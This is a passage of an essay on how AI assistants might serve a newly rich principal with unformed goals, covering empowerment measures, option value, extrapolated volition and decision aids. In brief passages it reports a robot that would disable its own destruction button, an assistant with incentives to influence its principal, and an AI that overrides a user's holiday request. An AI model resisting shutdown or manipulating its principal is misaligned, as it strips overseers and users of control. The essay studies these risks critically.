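| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to follow the cook's lead. It waited until the cook put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. The cooks were programs trained to imitate human players.

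Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment, E, and the reward J that a person earns on average across the goals she might have:

J ≥ (e/β) · √E

where β is again how reliably she chooses. Higher empowerment thus raises the minimum she can expect. The proof assumes that every state is reachable, that the assistant looks far enough ahead, and that all possible reward functions are equally likely. The last assumption is implausible for people, who are much more likely to want a hospital than most random arrangements of the world.

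Effective empowerment has another drawback for someone with unformed goals, which is that it can never exceed the variety in what she does. If Mara answers "not yet" every morning, her effective empowerment is 0 bits, even if the assistant would carry out any order she gave. An assistant trained on this measure would have a reason to get her to give orders, and more varied ones, before she had any purpose in mind. This problem does not arise in the tests, because a cook always has something to do.

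Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could attain. For each possible goal g, the assistant estimates C(g), the chance that she would achieve it if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her power is

log₂ Σ C(g)²

If she can be sure of attaining any one of k goals, her power is log₂ k bits. Squaring the probabilities of success favours reliability. Two goals she can be sure of give her 1 bit, while four goals she would each achieve only half the time give her 0, since log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0. The assistant asks what she would do under each goal in turn, so hesitation alone doesn't reduce her power.

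In their test, a simulated person wants to reach a certain square on a grid but is stuck behind a locked door. The robot does not know which square she wants. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the doorway so she could pass.

The method of Ellis and colleagues is the only one of the three with results from real people. Their assistant completes computer code. They reason that predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that part and stop where a real decision begins. To train it, they cut off a human-written program at a random point and have a language model estimate how likely the next stretch of text was. The assistant learns to supply the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 80 percent and the model gives the next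 three words probabilities of 90, 90 and 50 percent, the assistant learns to write two words and stop, because the first two have a combined probability of 81 percent and all three have about 41 percent.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 78 percent said they would rather use the one trained to empower (p = 0.015). It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. The programmers accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the ordinary assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. They did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant, so its main advantage may have been that it interrupted less.

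These experiments show that an assistant can be useful without knowing someone's goal, but every person or simulated person in them had one. The cooks wanted soup and the programmers wanted their code to pass the tests. Mara has no settled goal, so a rule that worked for code could mislead her assistant. Very rich people often set up charitable foundations, so a language model might rate "set up a foundation" as the predictable next step and treat it as routine paperwork, even though it would be one of the largest decisions of her life.

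### Help that suits almost any goal

Money, security, accurate information and good staff would help with nearly anything Mara might later want. AI safety researchers call these convergent instrumental subgoals, and usually worry that an AI system will pursue them for itself. But an assistant could pursue them on its user's behalf, and a designer could judge how well it did so without knowing the user's final goals.

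Some resources suit certain goals better than others. In an example from one version of the proposal, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people buy solar panels that absorb one color or the other. If the user has no opinion and 60 percent of all panels sold absorb green, the assistant spends 60 percent of her money on green-absorbing panels and the rest on blue. Whichever color the sun turns, she produces the same share of the world's energy as before. For Mara, this would mean spreading her investments roughly as other investors do.

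Critics object that copying other people also copies their mistakes. If everyone else spent heavily on a hopeless search, so would the assistant. The reply is that the principal would at least not fall behind them, and that the rule is meant to last only until someone has worked out better beliefs. Copying seems good enough for looking after a fund for a few months, but it would be a poor way to decide what the fund is for.

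Mara is also unusual in already having more money than she knows how to use. She is short of knowledge about large projects and of people she can trust to run them. An assistant pursuing useful subgoals for her should spend more effort on helping her gain both than on making the ten billion grow.

The fifth constraint in Kanwal and Tran's model is similar. The less certain the assistant is about a person's preferences, or the more those preferences conflict or change, the more it should favour actions that preserve or expand her ability to shape her own future. Unlike the other constraints, this one has no formula. The measures above count only what a person can bring about in the world, but Kanwal and Tran also want the assistant to preserve her ability to change her beliefs and values. If Mara could still afford any project but had heard about nothing except hospitals for a year, the assistant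 would have broken this constraint.

### The worth of an option

An assistant told to keep Mara's options open needs some way to compare one set of options with another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show how easily this goes wrong. They start from three axioms:

- **No choice.** Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none.
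- **More is freer.** A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each sounds reasonable, but together they imply that the freedom a set offers depends only on how many options it contains. For example, a blue hospital alone and a forest alone offer equal freedom because neither leaves any choice. Independence means they remain equal when a green hospital is added to each, so choosing between a blue and a green hospital offers exactly as much freedom as choosing between a forest and a green hospital. Repeating such steps makes all sets of the same size equal and every larger set freer than every smaller one. Three hospitals in different colours would then offer more freedom than one hospital and one forest.

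Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting rule "naive". Independence is the natural axiom to give up, because adding a green hospital to a set of options adds little if the set already has a blue one. Later economists have proposed rules that depend on how different the options are, or that count an option only if it matters to the set.

Empowerment has the same weakness. It gives 1.58 bits to three buttons for hospitals of different colours, but only 1 bit to two buttons for a hospital and a forest. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on which goals are on the list. Colour counts if "a blue hospital" and "a green hospital" are separate goals, but not if the goal is "a place to treat the sick". They suggest drawing up the list from the general human goals that language models have learned about, so that nobody needs data on Mara herself. But those goals come mostly from people who never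 had ten billion dollars, so the list could leave out the options that are new to her.

Kreps's formula handles the coloured hospitals correctly, because a second hospital adds value only if Mara might come to care about its colour. But the formula depends on her possible future tastes, which the assistant can influence. Any measure of which options are worth keeping seems to need some information about her tastes. A designer could settle for a rough list of very different kinds of project that Mara can add to but the assistant can't edit.

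### Long menus

Nor does Mara necessarily benefit from seeing every option. In Kreps's model an extra item never makes a menu worse, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, get a different result by assuming that people make mistakes. Suppose a person wants one item out of k and follows the choice rule used in reward learning, with reliability β. Her chance of picking the right one is

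e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

which falls as the menu grows. With reliability rewarded by squaring, as before, her power is greatest at about k = e^β − 1. If β is 3, that makes 19 items. With 5 items she would find what she wanted 83 percent of the time and have 1.8 bits of power. With 19, she would find it 53 percent of the time and have 2.4 bits. With 100, the figures drop to 17 percent and 1.5 bits.

The calculation supports limiting the length of menus, but its "best" length is hard to recommend because Mara misses what she wants almost half the time. It also assumes that she already knows what she wants. She reads a list of projects to find out what appeals to her, so no item on it is the right one yet.

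A long list may also harm Mara by making the choice unpleasant. Some economists model people who dislike a menu more when it contains options they cannot compare, because facing such a choice is unpleasant. Mara might feel this way about the city hospital and the forty rural clinics, which she could not rank. The economists add that putting off a choice gains nothing if the two options will never become comparable.

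The assistant can keep a project available without describing it to its principal. It could keep two hundred projects available and describe only six. It would have to choose the six carefully, since six projects of different kinds would preserve more of her freedom than six designs for a hospital.

### The price of waiting

Mara herself loses very little by waiting. If the fund earned 4 percent a year, it would grow by about $1.1 million a day while she thought. Most of the harm would fall on people she could have helped. If a malaria programme could save a life for $5,000, $100 million would save 20,000 people, but it could not save anyone who died before she gave it. Kreps's formula doesn't include this harm unless someone adds it.

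An assistant can also close options by doing nothing. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that loggers will clear the forest while Mara decides, and that she would then have to settle for something worth 2. If she comes to love wilderness, she can expect only 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. Waiting is now worth 7.6, so it adds 1.6 rather than 4. It would be worth giving up as much as 2.4 to keep the forest standing until she decides.

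A defender of waiting can point out that Mara could spend part of the fund and keep the rest. If she gave $100 million of her ten billion dollars to the malaria programme this week, 99 percent would remain. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for the bulk of the money and weakest for small, urgent projects that she would be glad to have funded with almost any tastes she might acquire. Someone still has to judge which projects those are, and if the assistant found a new emergency every week, it could spend the fund before she had formed any goals.

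### Choices that close other choices

Many good things require people to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child, which leaves them far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might hinder that choice. The rural clinics pose a similar problem. A doctor may move her family to a remote region for a job that Mara has promised to fund for ten years, but not for one that Mara could cancel next month.

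Kreps's model cannot represent a wish to give up options, because it assumes a menu is at least as good as any part of it. Dekel and colleagues extend the model so that a person can prefer to have fewer options. For instance, Mara might want to put part of the fund beyond her reach if she expected to be tempted to spend it on art.

An assistant can respect this by distinguishing the options it closes from those its principal closes. Heitzig and Potham's robot delays an irreversible action to confirm the order, but it eventually obeys, because a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain any goal. It also commits in advance to how it will respond to her orders, so that she can plan better.

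In the paper's example, the robot does best by asking for confirmation once. The person gives the wrong order, or the wrong reply, 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. If immediate success has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.89 when the robot obeys the first order, 0.96 when it asks for confirmation once, and slightly less than 0.96 when it asks twice. Asking once reduces the chance that the robot carries out the wrong order from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent.

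This deals with slips, such as pressing the wrong button. Mara's "a hospital, I suppose" was not a slip, and she would probably have said the same thing a minute later. To find out whether she had a settled goal, the assistant would have to leave more time between the order and the confirmation, while avoiding the career chatbot's repeated questions.

### Other people's options

Ten billion dollars gives Mara power over people who never agreed to it. If she buys the only building land in her home town in case she later wants to build a hospital, nobody else can build there. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses simulated people to study this situation, in which an assistant serves one user in a space shared with a bystander. An assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves her with less influence over the future than she would have had with a reference assistant. The paper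 concludes that this can happen even in very simple settings.

Heitzig and Potham's answer is to have the assistant look after everyone's power. They combine people's powers, I₁, I₂ and so on, into the total

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−Iₕ)

in which people with little power matter most. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and P is 0. If one of them loses her last bit, her term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and P is negative however powerful the other becomes. The assistant therefore could not justify taking away a villager's last real choice by giving more choices to Mara.

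Under the same formula, Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that can divide resources between two people to prefer an equal split, at least if a person's power rises in proportion to her resources. If such a robot controlled Mara's fund, it might well give most of the money away before she had decided anything. Some people would welcome that, but it would reflect the designers' view of what the fund is for. A more modest rule would let the assistant serve Mara as long as it left others at least as many options as a reference assistant would have left them.

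The assistant's own power matters too. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot doing research for people might gain more power than they do if it alone could understand some of the results. They also calculate that in most cases the robot would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently be able to do less without the robot. For someone whose goals are still forming, getting rid of the assistant is one of the options most worth protecting, particularly if she suspects that her new goals came from it. A designer would have to guarantee that option separately.

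### Mara's first month

On the first evening, the assistant moves the fund into a wide spread of investments that Mara can sell within days, and protects it against theft. It does the work that almost any project would need, such as finding her an independent lawyer and an accountant. It doesn't set up a charitable foundation, because money given to one is usually hard to get back. It also doesn't announce the fund, because she couldn't make people forget about it afterwards. She still has her day job, and if she wants time off, the assistant suggests trying unpaid leave before resigning.

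The assistant treats its principal's remark about a hospital as one possibility among several, so it does not hire architects. Suppose a suitable site costs $10 million and the owner will accept $200,000 for the right to buy it at that price within a year. The assistant recommends paying if the site might otherwise be sold and nobody else is waiting to build there. To avoid steering her towards hospitals, it looks just as hard for other opportunities that may disappear, such as threatened forests and clinics about to close.

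In the second week, it brings her a few urgent requests. One malaria programme needs $20 million, or 0.2 percent of the fund, before the rainy season. The assistant explains what the money would do, who estimated the benefits and what would happen if she refused, and she decides. They also agree on a monthly limit for such spending, so that emergencies cannot use up the fund unnoticed.

She and the assistant agree in advance that she must confirm any large, irreversible order once, two weeks after giving it. If she does, the assistant acts, even if the project closes off many others. She can shorten the wait for good reason, and she can dismiss the assistant at any time without losing access to her money or records.

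On the last day of the month, the assistant shows her which sites were sold while she waited, which programmes went without funds, and which payments kept other options open. If her ideas have become clearer, she may be ready to commit part of the fund. Otherwise, waiting another month will help only if something in that time gives her a better idea of what she wants.

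## Acting on what the principal would want after reflection

While Mara waits for a better idea of what she wants, loggers may clear the forest and the malaria programme may run out of money. Her assistant could try to predict what she will want after reflection and act on that now. This is called extrapolation, and the wiser Mara whose wishes the assistant predicts is her idealised self.

People do this for one another in small ways. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would not help Fred by handing him box A. Extrapolation can also correct for motives. *Normative extrapolated volition* describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness. He might change his mind if he saw how much of the wish came from bitterness towards people who wear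 them.

### What Yudkowsky's system would compute

Yudkowsky had in mind an extremely powerful AI that would serve all of humanity. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The AI models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what each person would want if she learned the relevant facts, thought for a year or matured for fifty, in contact with other people who were also maturing.
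3. It discounts traits that the person would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who does not hate, the AI disregards the wish.
4. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky's measures are spread (how unpredictable the result is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now).
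5. It looks for agreement between people, giving more weight to strong and clear wishes. A firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.
6. It acts on what people agree about. It needs more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Where people's choices are unpredictable, it leaves their options open, and if everything is too chaotic, it asks a programmer or shuts down.

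The system could also replace its own rules if people's extrapolated wishes favoured different ones. Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that it might be better to leave the rules about agreement out of the first version, because they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

Yudkowsky is much more cautious about one person extrapolating what another would want. He thinks a friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. He thinks a powerful AI calls for different precautions, since it could kill someone by granting their wish.

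### What Christiano's system would compute

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would produce one. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a process exactly. Christiano did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, but believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, fills in some of the details. Applied to Mara, it would work like this:

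1. The designers record data about Mara's brain and define a mathematical model of her that explains the data.
2. They define a hypothetical environment in which the modelled Mara has practically unlimited computing power.
3. She does whatever she likes there. Christiano expects that she would first make herself comfortable and create a community to work with, perhaps from copies of herself.
4. When she has finished thinking, she produces a single number.
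5. The real AI tries to make that number as high as possible.

The number can depend on what the AI does, because the hypothetical Mara can simulate the AI and score its behaviour. The AI only has to reason about what the process would produce, without running the whole thing. For example, it could be fairly sure that torturing people would lower the number.

But if the hypothetical Mara studies the AI, its choices could also affect her, so the AI would again have an incentive to influence the person it defers to, even though she is hypothetical. One answer in the discussion is that she should shut the AI out until she knows how to study it safely.

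Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* breaks the reflection into smaller questions. A person works on one question with a computer and an oracle. She can ask the oracle any other question, and it instantly returns what she would have concluded if she had started from that question with the same tools. To decide how to spend the first billion, Mara could ask how reliable the malaria estimates are and how much forests matter. The oracle would save her a great deal of work on the estimates, but on forests it could give her only the view she would have formed by thinking about them, and she has not formed one yet.

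### The case for extrapolating

The main fault of holding Mara to her first goals is that it would preserve her ignorance. Extrapolation avoids this. If she wants a hospital because she wrongly believes that the old one has closed, her idealised self would know that it is still open. Her moral views could improve too. Yudkowsky points out that racial segregation on American buses is within living memory, and that people today may be doing something just as bad without realising it.

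This approach also lets the assistant act before Mara has finished thinking. If the assistant could predict that in five years she would almost certainly decide she should have saved the forest, it could keep the loggers out now.

The assistant would also have less reason to manipulate Mara. One proposal in the online discussion *Alignment* is to tell an AI to do what its makers, as they were before it became superhuman, would have wanted after careful thought. If Mara's assistant had to do what she, as she was on the first evening, would have wanted after ten years' reflection, it would gain nothing by talking her into collecting art, because that would not change its prediction of those wishes. It might still change her if the predicted wishes required it, as happened to Derek, the reluctant poet.

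All of this assumes that Mara's reflection has a destination that the assistant could predict.

### The clinics or the forest first

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, questions that assumption. An imaginary robot might have its goal written in one place, such as "maximise paperclips", so engineers could make it cleverer and check that the goal had stayed the same. Human values are a tangle of feelings, habits and beliefs, with no such place to look. Extrapolation is supposed to turn that tangle into a consistent set of values, so there is no earlier consistent set to check the result against.

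The result may also depend on the order of events. Carlsmith describes a man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have read the same books later and taken less from them. A critic quoted in *Alignment* adds that even a person's mood when she hears an argument could affect which arguments she comes to trust.

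Suppose two designers each plan two months of reflection for the idealised Mara, one at the rural clinics and one with forest rangers. One designer starts with the clinics because people are dying there. The other starts with the forest because it may soon be gone. Let h be the share of her concern that goes to health care, with the rest going to wilderness, and suppose that each month moves her halfway towards whatever she has been living with. (Carroll and colleagues used the same rule for the cook who comes to enjoy carrying onions.)

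| Order | h at the start | h after one month | h after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics, then forest | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Forest, then clinics | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The first Mara ends up caring more about wilderness and the second more about health care. They visited the same places and learned the same facts, and nobody lied to either of them. If first impressions counted for more than recent ones, the results would swap, but the order would still matter.

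Ten more years of reflection might lead the two to agree, or each might spend that time finding better reasons for the view she already has. Nobody has run such an experiment, so an assistant could not assume that they would agree.

*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* proposes simulating all the ways a person could develop and combining the results. Averaging the two Maras equally gives h = 0.5, which is where she started. A larger set of simulations probably wouldn't average out so neatly. The designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each future Mara and whether to include one who had joined a cult.

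### Choosing a procedure

Carlsmith doubts that a designer can settle much by appealing to a neutral standard, such as what Mara would want if she knew everything. A fully informed version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and it might want to fill the world with patterns of light whose appeal no human could grasp. He would not know whether to trust that version over his own liking for a world of happy puppies. Knowing all the facts also doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another. Someone has to choose which abilities to add to a person and in what order, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted in *Alignment*, observes that there is no standard way to scale a human up.

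The designer could instead let Mara choose the method by which her idealised self reflects. But she may be as undecided about that as about the fund, and she could choose badly, for example by picking a method that fixed her beliefs too early. Asking her idealised self to choose the method is circular, and that self's approval would prove as little as Elsa's approval of the jazz cult. Each of the two Maras might likewise be glad that her own designer had planned the trip.

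More checking doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of Mara think for a thousand years, someone can still ask why there aren't a hundred, or who will check their work. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting rules could lead to different final rules, each best by its own standard, and does not mind much as long as people end up somewhere good to live. That tolerance makes sense when the alternative is human extinction. Mara can usually take another few months instead, so the same tolerance is harder to justify if her assistant determines her goal by choosing the order of her visits.

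### Dai and Christiano on idealised people

An idealised Mara would have at least one advantage over the real one, because she could wait until she was ready to meet strange ideas. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, and Christiano agree on this. Another researcher objected that people who judge from safe surroundings may lack relevant experience. For example, the journalist Christopher Hitchens called waterboarding acceptable until he underwent it himself. Christiano answered that an idealised person can seek out any experience she thinks would improve her judgement, and Dai replied similarly.

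According to *Alignment*, Dai has argued that different life experiences make a different person with different values, so watching someone in artificial surroundings cannot reveal one complete set of values. Dai has also warned that an idealised person who was partly selfish might look after herself and neglect the real person. For example, the hypothetical Mara might prefer to spend another century in her pleasant simulated house rather than settle the real Mara's affairs.

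Christiano concedes that idealising people could damage their judgement in some ways. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he notes that someone with apparently infinite computing power would soon realise she was hypothetical, which might change how much she cared about hypothetical people. Others in that discussion worried that the person would grow resentful, put off the task indefinitely or become a different person because of her early choices about where to live.

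Christiano's remedy, in a reply to Carlsmith's essay, is to idealise a person in small steps, so that each version is only slightly wiser than the last and approves the next. He thinks this is useful when people are too busy with a catastrophe to work out what is good. But even the early steps involve value judgements, and once the obvious and urgent problems are gone, hard questions remain about which kind of idealising is best.

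So Christiano defends idealised people as a better guide than hurried ones, while Dai's objections count against treating them as the final authority. For Mara, the most trustworthy idealised version might be one who had slept, read the cost estimates and talked to her sister. The assistant could predict that version's wishes most safely, but it also has the least need to, because the real Mara could do all three things within a week.

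### When parts of the principal disagree

Mara wants to keep the fund secret, but she also wants to hide nothing from her sister. *The self-unalignment problem* models a person like her as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns the parts' wishes into actions. An assistant could extrapolate what Mara would want after reflection by giving each part more time to think and then finding a better bargain between them.

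The essay gives an example of how badly this can go. A man asks an AI for a nice place to spend a holiday with his partner. The AI simulates years of his inner dialogue, concludes that only a fear of living alone keeps him in the relationship, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up. It may have correctly predicted what parts of him would conclude, but it has overruled the process by which he actually makes decisions.

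More thinking time may also help some parts more than others. Mara's wish to save lives comes with numbers, so a program could quickly turn it into a detailed plan. Her interest in wilderness is vaguer and might still be taking shape when the bargaining begins. Asking how she would like to settle the conflict may just recreate it among her preferences about her preferences, because several combinations of both kinds of preference could each be stable. According to the essay, Yudkowsky's proposal is on the right track but too vague to turn into code.

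Groups have the same problem. Yudkowsky's rule gives more weight to wishes that people hold with strong emotion or base on a settled philosophy. In the small country that has discovered gas, a party with a long-standing plan for the money could outweigh an undecided majority who might have rejected the plan after a year of public debate.

### Acting only where the predictions agree

Extrapolation can be defended without assuming that there is one correct idealised self. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible version of him would devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake by almost any standard he might adopt. An assistant could predict the results of many reasonable reflection procedures and act only where most of them agree.

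Suppose Mara's assistant considers 20 reflection procedures and requires at least 18 of the 20 resulting Maras to approve any action. All 20 might want to protect the fund from thieves, 19 might pay the malaria programme its $20 million, and 18 might pay to keep the forest standing for another year. For the bulk of the money, nine might favour health care, six wilderness and five the arts, so no option would reach 18. If the approved actions cost $100 million in total, 99 percent of the fund would remain unallocated.

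These approved actions are much the same as those of an assistant that keeps options open. The main difference is that the assistant also uses the predictions to warn its principal. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves are 80 percent likely to place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Similarly, if 16 of the 20 Maras came to treasure a certain marsh, the assistant shouldn't spend a billion dollars on the marsh, but it should tell Mara about the prediction before she builds there.

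Agreement is also weaker evidence if all the predictions have the same source. If one language model simulated all 20 Maras, they might agree because of something the model learned in training. A designer could use different models and procedures, though these might still share some mistakes.

*Alignment* offers a bolder defence, that a result can depend on the path and still be very good. There may be many futures that people would love, and picking one at random would be far better than what they have now. Suppose each idealised Mara assigns a value of 10 to her favourite of the three causes, 6 to each of the others and 2 to leaving the money idle forever. A random choice is worth 22/3, or about 7.3, to each of them, so they would all prefer it to idleness. But if the real Mara could wait, form a goal and then choose for herself, she would get 10 minus the value lost through delay. She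 should wait if that loss is less than about 2.7. The defence works best in emergencies, or if she is unlikely ever to decide.

### Idealised selves as advisers

The calculation leaves out any value in Mara's making the choice herself. Carlsmith thinks that at some point a person has to create her values, not just discover them. Even if every procedure led to the same idealised self, she could reject it. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of Harry Potter. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow such a self and work towards another ideal.

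Carlsmith says he has no complete answer to what makes such a choice more than arbitrary when no standard determines which option is right. But he expects it to differ from picking between two identical tins of soup, because the person is not indifferent. On this view, people make such choices throughout reflection, including when they decide which books to read and which teachers to trust. If an assistant did all the reflecting and left Mara only the final approval, it would have made most of these choices for her.

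Carlsmith still finds idealised selves useful as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere, watch the effects of his actions and take as long as it likes, but is not much cleverer than him. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He becomes less confident in its advice as he imagines the ghost becoming harder to understand.

Mara's assistant, for example, could tell her that nine of the 20 versions it predicted had put health care first, and that most of those nine had visited the clinics last. She would learn that the order of her visits might matter, which she could not have learned from a single recommendation.

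Yudkowsky argues against showing people even the reasoning behind their extrapolated wishes, because they should develop their own philosophies. This concern applies strongly to someone with unformed goals. If the assistant told Mara that she would probably come to love wilderness, she could be swayed by the forecast and so make it come true. Showing her the whole range of predictions would reduce this risk, though she might still settle on the most common one. The assistant could also keep the forecasts to itself unless she asked, and help her arrange to see both the clinics and the forest.

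## Helping the principal deliberate

Even if Mara visits the clinics and the forest, she still has to make up her own mind about them. Deliberation support means helping her think about what to want. The assistant might find evidence, point out a contradiction or arrange for her to try something, but it would not tell her what the fund is for.

Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, describe a machine that questions people about their moral reasons. They prefer it to a machine that asks a person for her values once and then calculates what she should do, because that would leave her little part in the reasoning. Mara could not give that second kind of machine a list of values. But if she said that every life counts equally and also that she wanted a hospital in her home town, a Socratic assistant could ask why patients there should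 come first. She might realise that she feels she owes something to the people who raised her, or she might drop the idea of the hospital.

The philosopher Will MacAskill wants assistants to go a little further. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he favours a middle course between an AI that obeys like a hammer and one that pursues only its own goals. Assistants would encourage users to reflect on their values and consider other people, without promoting a particular moral view. They could sometimes nudge a user towards what she would, on reflection, think better for her. Wiblin points out that many people would find this creepy, especially if they disagreed with the values of whoever had trained the assistant.

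MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, often without strong views about the result. Because they would be "happy to be guided in one way or another", an assistant's character would matter most when its principal's views were weakest. The middle course works well when Mara already has a relevant value. For instance, she would want to know that her building site could flood the neighbours. The middle course is less useful for deciding whether she should care more about forests or music.

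### What patient decision aids achieve

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on helping people make unfamiliar choices. A pregnant woman may have to decide whether to have her fetus screened for an abnormal number of chromosomes, and the right answer depends partly on what she would do with the result. Many clinics offer a decision aid, such as a booklet, a video or a website. According to a definition in *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, an aid must at least make the decision explicit and describe the options, including leaving things as they are, and their outcomes.

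*The Meaning of Screening* summarises the 2024 review of decision aids by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. The review covers 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. The aids raised people's knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made them 1.94 times as likely to judge their risks accurately (95 percent confidence interval 1.64 to 2.34). If 30 out of 100 patients would judge a risk correctly without an aid, about 58 would with one. The aids also reduced inner conflict about the decision, and the reviewers found no evidence that they increased anxiety or regret.

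Patients were also more likely to make choices that fitted their values when an aid included a value-clarification exercise, such as rating how much they cared about avoiding surgery compared with living longer. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) pooled trials of these exercises and found that they reduced the share of people whose choices conflicted with their stated values by about 4 percentage points, and reduced inner conflict by 0.2 standard deviations.

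These effects are modest, and a match between choices and values is hard to interpret when the values are still forming. Suppose an exercise leads Mara to say she values visible results, and she then picks the hospital. Her choice fits her stated value, but the exercise may have helped produce both. The gains in knowledge don't have this problem, because researchers can check her answers against the facts.

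A patient also usually chooses among a few treatments that her doctor can list, but nobody can list everything Mara could do with ten billion dollars. A decision aid would be most useful to her later, once she had a short list. She needs other kinds of help to make that list.

### Questions before suggestions

A first example can bias later answers towards it, so the assistant should ask Mara some questions before it describes any projects. It could start by asking which day at the hospital made her angriest, whose work she envies, or what she missed during the years of night shifts. These are easier for her than "What should the fund be for?", which she has no answer to yet. She could write her answers alone, before the assistant responds to any of them.

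The assistant should also accept "I don't know" as an answer. Users of the career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues studied made their weakest commitments when it asked them again. If Mara doesn't answer a question, she may only need to see or try something first.

A fair objection to this approach is that questions steer people too. If the assistant asks which patients the hospital failed, Mara will think about health care, whereas if it asks where she was happiest as a child, she may think of a river. Ten questions like the first would fill her notes with medicine, even though the assistant had recommended nothing. Careful instructions may not prevent this, since Rahman and colleagues told chatbots not to recommend a decision and the chatbots still shifted people's values for a while.

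A designer can limit the steering without eliminating it. People with very different outlooks could write the questions, and Mara could see the whole set, skip some and add her own. The assistant could also tell her why it was asking each one. If she noticed that every question led back to patients, she could complain or change the subject.

### Plans that differ in kind

Open questions will not be enough for everyone. In *DiscoverLLM*, concrete options helped simulated users with creative writing. So after a few weeks of questions, Mara's assistant could show her four or five plans that differ in kind, such as a hospital, a forest reserve, a music school and another year of waiting.

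The assistant should describe each plan in the same amount of detail. If the hospital comes with drawings and a list of future patients while the music school gets one paragraph, the assistant has practically chosen for her. It could ask a supporter of each plan to write the case for it and a skeptic to write the case against it.

The order of the plans may also affect her, so the assistant could show them again later in a different order. Suppose the hospital comes first in the first week, and Mara gives it 8 out of 10 and the forest 6. Two weeks later the forest comes first, and she gives each of them 7. If coming first adds the same amount b to either project, then

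hospital: L + b = 8 and L = 7, so b = 1

forest: M = 6 and M + b = 7, so b = 1

where L and M are her scores without the advantage of coming first. She prefers the hospital by one point, although the first round suggested a lead of two and the second a tie.

This estimate assumes that her tastes stayed the same for two weeks and that she did not repeat her old scores from memory. Neither assumption is certain for someone whose goals are still forming. The method is more reliable for ruling out a goal. If her favourite changes whenever the order does, the assistant should not treat it as her goal.

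### Trials small enough to undo

Some likes and dislikes appear only with experience, so Mara could try parts of each project before committing. She might spend a month with a committee that decides which rural clinics get repairs, and another with rangers settling a dispute with farmers. It would help her to see the dull work too, because a guided tour would show her mainly what the staff are proud of.

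In the earlier example of two equally likely tastes, the right project scored 10, the wrong one 2 and a blind choice 6 on average. If a trial points to the right project 80 percent of the time, following it scores

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

The trial is therefore worth up to 2.4. At 50 percent accuracy it would be worth nothing.

But trying a project can also create the preference it seems to reveal. If a month with rangers makes almost anyone love forests, Mara can't infer much from her enthusiasm afterwards about how she would have felt after a month at the clinics. Spending the same time on each project would make the comparison fairer, and a few weeks at home in between would let the excitement fade. The order of the visits might still influence her, so she could toss a coin to decide it rather than have the assistant choose.

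Even if Mara can easily leave a project she is trying out, her leaving may be much harder on other people. If she opened a clinic to see whether she enjoyed running one, nurses might move there for jobs that would end if she lost interest. She can avoid this by joining projects that already exist and would continue without her.

### Waiting, and people who can disagree

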